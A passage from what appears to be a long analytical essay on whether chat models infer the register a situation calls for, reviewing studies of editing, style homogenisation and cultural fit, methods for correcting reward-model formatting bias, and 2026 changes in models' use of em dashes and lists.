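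Mancoridis and colleagues treat these failures as a lack of understanding. They argue that a definition is good evidence of understanding in people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. Models can fail in other ways, so a correct definition is weaker evidence that they understand. This supports Queloz and Beckmann's point that abilities don't go together in models as they do in people, but it also weakens an easy defence of the model that wrote Tom's note. If a correct definition doesn't show that a model grasps a rhyme scheme, then saying "a condolence note should be brief and warm" doesn't show that it grasps what Tom needs. However, the models they tested are now old, and a writer can know what a rhyme is without being able to rhyme.

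### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal state to find out what it has inferred without asking it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers inside a model as it processes a message. The probe could identify the sender's purpose even when the message didn't state it. In three of the six models, the normal output didn't reflect this purpose, but adjusting the internal state directly (steering) made the output reflect it.

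This study is the best evidence that a model can infer an unstated purpose and not act on it. The steering matters because a probe alone can detect information that the model never uses. But the study concerns the sender's goal rather than which style would suit. The study also acknowledges that the models may differ in how readily they offer feedback, not only in ability, which would make the failure more a matter of default behavior than of inability.

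*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. A classifier reading the internal state of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 98.2 percent at separating hazardous cases from harmless ones, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1 percent of the hazards. These figures aren't directly comparable. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, and a system could rank every case correctly but still catch only 45 percent of hazards if its threshold for flagging them were high. Mechanistic methods also failed to correct the model's errors in this study. The same could be true of register. A probe might detect that a user is bereaved and needs plain prose, even if the model can't use that information when it writes.

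### Editing other people's writing

Editing seems a good test of whether a model understands unstated wishes, since most people who ask for corrections want to keep their own voice. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with expert feedback and the student's own revision, and had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the original drafts. When the students revised their essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent. In what the paper calls minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models "are unable to infer and preserve user preferences in writing".

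The instruction for a "minimal" edit undermines that conclusion. It told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which hardly asks for restraint. A separate instruction asked the models to revise the essay for grammar. To measure how far an edit changed the meaning, the researchers turned each draft into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between the two versions. Without the expert's feedback, the results for two of the models were:

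| Model | "Minimal" rewrite | Grammar revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.240 | 0.051 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.347 | 0.039 |

The grammar revisions moved the essays only a fifth to a ninth as far, so the models do respond to a narrower request. The expert often asked for changes to the content, so the larger shifts with feedback are partly a result of the models following instructions.

The comparison also favors the human writers, who were revising their own work and knew which opinions and phrases they cared about, whereas the models had only the draft and the instruction. A fairer comparison would give the same draft and instruction to a human editor who had never met the writer. Most of the shift in the "minimal" condition is therefore evidence of missing information, although a good editor would probably guess that a student wants to keep some of her "I"s.

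One grammar revision is harder to excuse because it changed the student's meaning. She had written that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America perhaps wasn't ready for them. In Claude Haiku's version, the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits and America isn't ready. This reverses her reason, which now contradicts her conclusion. The draft contained everything the model needed to avoid the error. The model may have failed to infer what she meant or failed to act on it, but either way, the error is a better reason to doubt its understanding than any number of lost pronouns.

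A much larger study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven collections and found a similar loss of individuality. In Reddit stories, local news and computer-science abstracts, the complexity of people's writing varied less after ChatGPT's release. This part of the study was observational, so other changes could have contributed. The variation in abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT.

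The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 older stories and 1,000 older abstracts. Where the variance in complexity fell significantly, it fell by 21 to 50 percent, while the meaning stayed much the same. The variance rose in one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. In other collections, the writers had filled in questionnaires or the researchers knew facts about them, such as their political party. When these texts were rewritten, classifiers became about six points worse at predicting traits such as age and personality from them.

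This study is mainly relevant to missing information and barely relevant to inference. The paper describes instructions to rephrase, polish or correct a text, but none to keep the author's voice. The study also measures differences between people writing in the same register, which Biber and Conrad would mostly call style. A model could erase what distinguishes one storyteller from another and still write stories quite differently from abstracts.

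The rewrites also show, in a small way, that even an old model could adopt a style once someone named it. In a story about a captive strapped to a chair, GPT-3.5 wrote "I couldn't move much, but I could still turn my body side to side" when asked for plain language, and "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained" when asked for an academic version. This is only one example, and it doesn't show that either version matches what people would write, but a model that can produce both sentences on request isn't confined to one register. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the study, notes that researchers still don't know why models preserve some traces of an author and weaken others.

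### Writing for particular groups and cultures

People also often leave the social group of the reader or writer unstated. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities of lower and higher social status. They gave GPT-5 and three open models the first 25 words of each text and tried three instructions: complete the text, complete it in the same style, and complete it in the same style given the writer's social status. They then compared the completions with the original texts on 94 features.

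Without the label, the models adapted only slightly. On Reddit, for instance, they used words of similar length for both groups, although the higher-status writers used longer ones. With the label, all four models exaggerated the difference, using shorter words for the lower-status group than its members really use and longer words for the higher-status group. In the earlier equation, naming the group raised $b$ for word length from near 0 to above 1. The models could therefore vary word length, and they associated it with status.

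The jump suggests that the models either hadn't identified the group from 25 words or had identified it and not acted. The study can't separate these explanations, but researchers could test them by asking both models and people to guess the writer's status from the same 25 words. If people couldn't do it either, the information was missing. There is some reason to expect that, because the two groups wrote very similarly, with Reddit posts that differed by only a seventh of a school year on a standard measure of reading difficulty. The researchers also chose the communities by topic, using poverty and frugality for one group and hobbies such as golf and sailing for the other, so some differences may come from the topic rather than status.

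A model's choice of verbs can also suggest that it has misjudged the relationship between writer and reader. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) found that models use "should" and "have to" less than people do, but generally match or exceed people on "must" and "cannot". A parent says "you have to", while a library notice says "patrons must". A model that uses the notice's wording in a message to a friend may have misread the friendship, or it may simply have learned the formal verbs from formal text, which is the explanation Hart and colleagues favour. Because they counted words in finished texts, their results show how models write but not whether models understood the relationship.

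Havaldar and colleagues tested inference more directly, because their models only had to choose a reply rather than write one. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) contains 48 short conversations, each with five replies that say the same thing in different styles. In one, a friend who failed an exam describes his new study routine proudly, neutrally or humbly. Three people from each of eight countries picked the most appropriate reply. Five models were then given the situation, the relationship and the culture, and tried to match those choices. Average accuracy ranged from 49 percent for India to 64 percent for the United States.

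These scores look poor, but they are hard to interpret because of how the benchmark marks answers. It numbers the replies from 1 to 5 and accepts any within a range around the annotators' average, which widens when the annotators disagree. In the paper's example, replies 1, 2 and 3 all count as correct, so a random guess would succeed 60 percent of the time. If all three annotators had agreed, only one reply would have counted, and a guess would have succeeded 20 percent of the time. An average of 49 percent could therefore be far above chance or below it. Questions are also easier for countries whose annotators disagree more, which complicates comparisons between countries.

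Even so, the design rules out two of the three causes better than the other studies do. The models had the relevant facts and didn't have to write anything, so their errors mostly concern inference. But they failed to infer how people in a particular country tend to talk. A British visitor to Japan might make the same mistakes while fully understanding what a friend was trying to do.

### How much a fitting register would prove

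The reasons for using register to test whether a model understands a user's intent are largely practical. The user hasn't stated the requirement, so the model has to infer it from the situation. Almost anyone can see that a condolence note shouldn't have headings, without expert knowledge of the subject or access to the model's internals. The content can be entirely correct even when the register is wrong, so the test isolates the unstated part of the request. Because people ask for letters, summaries and messages all day, the test takes almost no effort and can reveal a fault long before it appears somewhere more serious.

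The objection is that a model could use the right register without working out what the user wants. Nieth and colleagues define human-likeness as producing a register's features at the rates people do. That is sensible for comparing texts, but a model could satisfy it by associating the word "condolence" with short sentences and no bullet points. Even people can match a style without working out what someone wants. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), a study of whether people and chat models come to write more like each other, notes that speakers adapt to one another largely unconsciously.

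Both positions can be right, depending on two probabilities. Let $a$ be the chance that a model that has inferred the fitting style also uses it, and $s$ the chance that a model that hasn't inferred it uses it anyway. By Bayes' rule, a fitting note multiplies the odds that the model inferred the style by $a/s$, and an unfitting note multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-s)$. With invented numbers:

| | $a$ | $s$ | After a fitting note | After an unfitting note |
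|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few habits, little surface matching | 0.95 | 0.10 | odds × 9.5 | odds ÷ 18 |
| Strong habits, much surface matching | 0.50 | 0.40 | odds × 1.25 | odds ÷ 1.2 |

One note nearly settles the question in the top row but is almost no evidence either way in the bottom row. Chat models are probably closer to the bottom row for ordinary requests, because training gives them strong formatting habits and their training text contains many ordinary condolence notes to imitate. An unfitting note for Tom is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to take in the bereavement. It is still good evidence that the bereavement didn't determine the layout, which is reason enough for the colleague to read the note before sending it.

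Researchers could move the test towards the top row by pairing requests that share key words but need different styles, which would make surface matching less useful. A condolence note to Tom should be plain, but a guide for managers on writing condolence notes may well need headings. If Tom had asked everyone for a list of memories of his father to pin up at the funeral, a list would be right. A model that reacts only to the word "condolence" will get at least one of these wrong.

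Researchers could weaken the effect of habit by telling the model that it needn't follow its usual format, without suggesting another. If the model then wrote Tom a plain note and managers a structured guide, it would have had to infer from each situation which format to use.

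## Whether correcting the bias restores variation in style

If biased rewards teach chat models to overuse headings and lists, developers can try to correct the rewards. Researchers have tested several corrections, and most make reward models favour formatting less. But a correction can lower the average amount of formatting without making it depend on the occasion. Tom's note might lose its headings only because the model now uses fewer headings everywhere.

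### Removing the formatted examples

The simplest repair is to delete every preference pair in which an answer contains bold text or a list, so that the reward model never learns that labellers tend to choose such answers. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a method that gives each answer two separate scores. They measured how often the reward model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer, and how accurate it was on RewardBench:

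| Measure | No repair | Deleting formatted pairs | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text wins | 89.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% |
| Lists win | 92.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary chat | 98.3% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy on hard chat | 71.4% | 64.4% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy on safety | 83.1% | 75.5% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy on reasoning | 85.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias but also 57 percent of the training pairs, and the reward model became less accurate in every category.

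Deletion has another weakness, which would remain even with unlimited data. A reward model whose scores don't depend on layout gives lists no advantage, so the optimal solution leaves the odds of a list unchanged. If the chat model has already learned from example answers to put lists in most of its letters, it will keep doing so. In the earlier DPO experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3's use of bold text and lists even rose under such a reward.

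Removing other biases doesn't correct the layout bias either. OffsetBias, which its developers retrained to remove several of them, favoured lists more than the original model did.

### Separate scores for content and layout

The two-score method, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from work on length bias, keeps all the data. The reward model has two outputs, or "heads", one for the quality of the answer ($r_A$) and one for its layout ($r_D$). During training, their sum has to predict the labellers' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. A second term in the training objective pushes the two heads apart. If $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in each answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers, training also tries to minimise

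$$\lambda\,\big(\,|\rho(r_A, n)| - \rho(r_D, n)\,\big)$$

This is smallest when the quality score has no correlation with layout and the layout score follows it closely. The layout head thus absorbs whatever part of the labellers' choices formatting can explain, and the developer then throws that head away. (The paper states that the researchers kept $r_D$ for their evaluation. This is probably a slip, because that score would strongly favour bold text.)

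The method worked badly at first for bold text, which appears in fewer than 2 percent of answers in some preference datasets. Many batches contained none, so the correlation was unstable, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 98.3 to as low as 81.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by sorting the pairs so that formatted answers were grouped in the same batches, and by skipping the extra term for batches without any. The table gives the results after these changes.

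These results show that a reward model can stop favouring layout and still judge content well, but not whether it can distinguish requests that suit a list from those that don't. Before testing accuracy, the researchers removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had the formatting, because a format bias could have affected those labels. That was sensible for their purpose, but it left no pairs that required judging whether formatting suited the request.

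A win rate near 50 percent is also ambiguous. If half of the test requests suit a list, a reward model would score 50 percent whether it preferred the list for exactly those requests or chose at random. The training term has the same ambiguity because it restricts only the average correlation across a batch of mixed requests. The quality score can still favour lists in recipes and penalise them in letters, as long as the two cancel out, but the term does not encourage this.

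Zhang and colleagues also used a corrected reward model to rank existing chat models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell three places to fifth. The ranking shows which existing answers score highest under the corrected reward, but a model trained on that reward might write quite different ones.

### Calibrating the scores

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores afterwards. For length, they can work out the average score $f(\ell)$ of answers with $\ell$ words and subtract it:

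$$r_{\text{length}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - f(\ell)$$

In the first section's example, the structured answer scored 2.0 and the plain one 1.2. If answers as long as the structured one average 1.9 and answers as long as the plain one average 0.9, subtracting those averages leaves calibrated scores of 0.1 and 0.3, so the plain answer ranks higher. But longer answers may also be better, as LMSYS noted about its style-controlled rankings, so the subtraction may remove some real quality. The correction is also the same for every request, so a long condolence note and an equally long safety report lose the same amount.

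Calibrating by prompt deals with features that raise a score whatever the request. The developer scores the same answer against many other requests $x'$ and subtracts the average:

$$r_{\text{prompt}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \overline{r(x',y)}$$

If headings add 0.5 to the score of any text, they add 0.5 to both terms and cancel out. This is the only one of these corrections that uses the request, so it is the most promising for register. However, a condolence note is a very bad answer to nearly every other request, and a reward model may score layout differently in very bad answers than in sensible ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues mention earlier work with a similar aim, removing "context-free artifacts" from reward models.

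### Training on pairs in which the biased answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues added new pairs of answers to the data instead of removing any. They looked for pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then paired the rewritten answer with the original chosen answer, which they labeled as the preferred one. They mixed these new pairs with ordinary ones from Arena and trained the reward models further on the mix. The method is called counterfactual data augmentation because each new pair contains an answer as it would have been with the feature.

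Averaged over five features, the share of pairs in which the reward models disagreed with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between how often reward models and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The average conceals large differences:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in points |
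|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The jargon result is the most relevant to grammar. The rewritten answers had heavier noun phrases as well as harder words, and people disliked them, so a reward that penalises this kind of writing is closer to what readers want. This result may be the best available evidence that correcting a reward could make chat models' prose less dense, although nobody in this experiment trained a chat model on the corrected reward.

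For structure, the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the original models already preferred structured answers about as often as people did. The added pairs trained the models to penalize structure, but the test questions were all factual, and most readers wanted structured answers to them. The same penalty might have helped with letters, but the test contained none.

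The method could easily teach the reward model to distinguish between requests instead. When the request is for a letter, GPT-4o would still add headings to the rejected answer. When it is for a packing list, GPT-4o would remove the list from the rejected answer, so that the preferred answer is the one with the list. A reward model trained on both kinds of pair couldn't fit them with one general preference about lists, and would have to take the request into account.

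### A lower default or a wider range

The difference between a general penalty and a reward that depends on the situation is easiest to see in numbers. A penalty of $c$ on lists reduces the advantage of a list by the same amount for every request:

$$d_{\text{new}}(x) = d(x) - c$$

In the best solution, this divides the odds of a list by $e^{c/\beta}$ in every situation. With $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of 0.19 divides them by about 7, and a penalty of 0.46 divides them by about 100. Here is how often an invented model would use a list before and after each penalty, compared with people and with a model trained on a reward that suits the situation:

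| Request | People | Before | Mild penalty (odds ÷ 7) | Heavy penalty (odds ÷ 100) | Situation-dependent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence note | 1% | 70% | 25% | 2% | 3% |
| Message to a housemate | 5% | 75% | 30% | 3% | 10% |
| Project report | 55% | 85% | 45% | 5% | 52% |
| Packing list | 95% | 90% | 56% | 8% | 91% |
| Average | 39% | 80% | 39% | 5% | 39% |
| Slope $b$ | 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

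The mild penalty makes the model's average rate of list use match people's exactly, but a quarter of condolence notes would still contain a list, and nearly half of packing lists would not. A developer who checked only the average would miss this and think the problem was solved. The slope improves a little because the original rates were so close to 100 percent that they could hardly differ. The heavy penalty produces a good condolence note, but it makes the model less sensitive to register than before, since the model now writes almost everything in paragraphs. A user who tried only the condolence note would not notice this and would prefer the heavily penalised model.

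### When a general penalty is enough

A general penalty can restore variation if the reward already distinguishes between situations but sets the overall level too high. Suppose that 80 percent of requests are practical and 20 percent personal, as in the earlier example, and that the reward model has learned an advantage for lists of +0.8 on practical requests and +0.1 on personal ones. Because both numbers are positive, a chat model that starts out using lists half the time will, with $\beta = 0.1$, end up using them in more than 99.9 percent of practical answers and 73 percent of personal ones.

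The average advantage over all requests is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. Subtracting it, as calibration by prompt would do if everything went well, gives +0.14 and −0.56. The same training now leads to these rates:

$$\text{practical: } \frac{e^{1.4}}{1+e^{1.4}} \approx 80\%, \qquad \text{personal: } \frac{e^{-5.6}}{1+e^{-5.6}} \approx 0.4\%$$

The same kind of subtraction that achieved little in the table works very well here because the odds of a list already differed far more between requests. Before the correction, they were about 1,100 times as high for practical requests as for personal ones, but lists were so common for both that most of the difference was hidden. In the table, the model's odds of using a list were only four times as high for a packing list as for a condolence note, so there was little variation for a penalty to uncover. If the reward model had learned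 the same advantage for lists on every request, calibration would have reduced it to zero everywhere and left the chat model's starting habits in place.

The evidence in earlier sections is mixed on which case is closer to real reward models. The Skywork models' scores in *RMGAP* partly reflected a requested style, so some distinction exists, at least when the user states the style. But the people who rated answers in the PRISM conversations liked lists about equally in all three types of conversation, so a reward model trained on their ratings would contain almost no distinction for a correction to uncover. Before choosing a correction, researchers could measure how much a reward model favors lists in letters, reports and recipes separately.

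### Rewards that depend on the situation

To vary with the situation, a reward needs information about what each situation calls for. That information could come from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. Physicians wrote the rubrics for grading 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench test, according to *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue of tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. A rubric for a condolence note could require plain paragraphs and everyday verbs, and one for a project report could require headings. These criteria would give the reward model information that the labeller's general verdict left out. But somebody has to write them, and a hurried writer might cover only content, in which case Tom's bulleted note would get full marks.

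Personalised rewards have the same limit as saved preferences, unless they learn a user's tastes separately for each kind of text. Google's May 2026 upgrade to Gmail goes some way towards this. Gemini can now learn a person's tone and choice of words from emails they have already written, according to *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The samples are at least in the right broad register, because they are emails. But if most of them went to clients, a draft to a bereaved friend might sound like a note to a client.

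Nieth and colleagues suggest using human writing itself as the standard, by training models to reduce their distance from human texts in each register. Their measure, MMD, compares two sets of texts, so it would first have to become a score for a single text. One natural way follows from its formula. For a text $y$ written in register $r$, the score would be

$$R_r(y) = \overline{k(x,y)} - \overline{k(y',y)}$$

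where $x$ runs over human texts in that register and $y'$ over the model's own. A text gains if it resembles human writing in the register and loses if it resembles everything else the model writes there. If the average similarity is 0.55 to the human texts and 0.70 to the model's own, the score is −0.15. When the two sets of texts match, the two averages are equal and there is nothing more to gain.

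This reward would address register directly, because the target changes with the situation. It would also avoid the weakness in labellers' votes, since nobody has to compare a list with a paragraph. Nieth and colleagues only propose the reward and don't train a model with it, so their paper doesn't show whether it works. The 67 features don't cover layout, so headings would have to be added. A model could use the right number of pronouns in a text that made no sense, so the training would also need a reward for content. Human texts may also be a poor target for some registers, since few users want a chat model to imitate the transcript of an unplanned conversation, including its false starts.

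The human standard is also changing. 爱范儿 describes a study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and other institutions, updated in July 2026, of more than 730,000 hours of podcast conversation. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in speech after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, even a short exchange with a chatbot could lead participants to use its preferred words in a later task. Developers who want a human standard would therefore do better to collect texts from before 2023, since otherwise the gap between models and people could shrink because people had changed rather than the models.

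### Style changes in 2026 models

Companies have been changing their models' styles, which offers a rough natural test of what happens when a conspicuous habit disappears. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), testers found that the model communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models.

Artificial Analysis compares models' styles in AA-PersonalityBench, which judges 30 personality traits, combines them into 8 indexes, and measures 21 other characteristics of how models communicate. 爱范儿 reports that each model answers the same 900 English questions without a system prompt, so differences between the two versions of Claude can't come from Anthropic's written rules about formatting. Fable 5.2's answers were 43 percent shorter than those of Fable 5.1, and other measures changed as much:

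| Measure | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per answer | 6.4 | about 0.05 |
| Gives the answer first (percentile among models) | 36 | 86 |
| Directness (percentile) | 60 | 86 |
| Richness of information (percentile) | 96 | 47 |
| Density of information (percentile) | 100 | 55 |

Shorter answers explain little of the 99 percent fall in em dashes. If the new model had used them at the old rate per word, it would still have averaged about 3.6 per answer.

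Yet when the benchmark compared the two versions for naturalness, Fable 5.2 had an estimated win rate of only 25 percent, even though it had largely lost the dashes that are one of the best-known signs of AI writing. The low win rate may have had nothing to do with the dashes, because the answers also became much shorter and more direct, and a curt answer can seem mechanical. Anthropic has not explained which change in training removed the dashes, so this is not evidence about any particular repair. It does show that a model can lose one habit almost completely and still become less natural overall.

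None of these figures compares one kind of question with another, so they can't show whether Fable 5.2 changes its style more or less than Fable 5.1 did. A percentile compares a model with other models, and a model could be in the 86th percentile for directness while answering every question in the same way. The em dashes are a partial exception, because an average close to zero leaves almost no room for variation. At 0.05 per answer, 900 answers contain about 45 dashes. Even if all of them were in the 90 answers that suited them best, those answers would average only half a dash each. The human essays in Freeburg's sample, by contrast, varied widely. In its use of dashes, Fable 5.2 looks like the heavily penalised model in the table, which stopped using lists almost everywhere.

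A study by Graphite, a digital marketing agency, found that other models overshot in the same way. The agency collected about 10,000 articles by people and had nine models write articles on the same topics. According to 爱范儿, GPT-6 Astra used em dashes about 88 percent less often than the human authors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly used them. The study also identified nearly 13,000 words, phrases and constructions that were more common in the models' articles. About 65 percent were typical of a single family of models, which supports the earlier finding that there are several AI styles.

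Graphite later added Claude Opus 5.5. Ten models wrote articles on 9,974 topics with one fixed prompt, which didn't ask them to imitate people or avoid known signs of AI writing (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). Graphite then measured how far word frequencies in each model's articles diverged from those in the human articles. The divergence was 19 percent lower for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, at 0.052 compared with 0.064. But Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as they appeared in the human articles.

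Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports that GPT models' choice of words has become less like people's. GPT-6 Astra's vocabulary is thus further from that of human writing, even though the model uses fewer em dashes than people do. Punctuation and vocabulary can evidently change independently, so a developer who removes the signs that readers complain about may not make the rest of the text any more like human writing.

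Graphite's comparison can't show variation between situations either, because every text is an article. Adding letters and reports would not be enough if the agency still pooled all the words. Suppose "I" makes up 6 percent of the words in people's letters and none in their reports, and the two collections are the same size. A model that used "I" for 3 percent of the words in both would match the pooled human rate, so the divergence for that word would be zero even though the model made no distinction between letters and reports.

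Researchers would have to calculate the divergence separately for each register, or run the questions in AA-PersonalityBench in groups, such as personal messages, explanations and plans. *Feedback Forensics*, an open-source toolkit for measuring models' personality traits, already supports a similar analysis. Its developers cite the wordy, emoji-heavy version of Llama 4 Maverick as a reason for building it. Anyone with access to both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 could give them the same requests for letters, reports and packing lists, measure the traits in each group, and see whether the groups had become more different from each other or had all shifted together.
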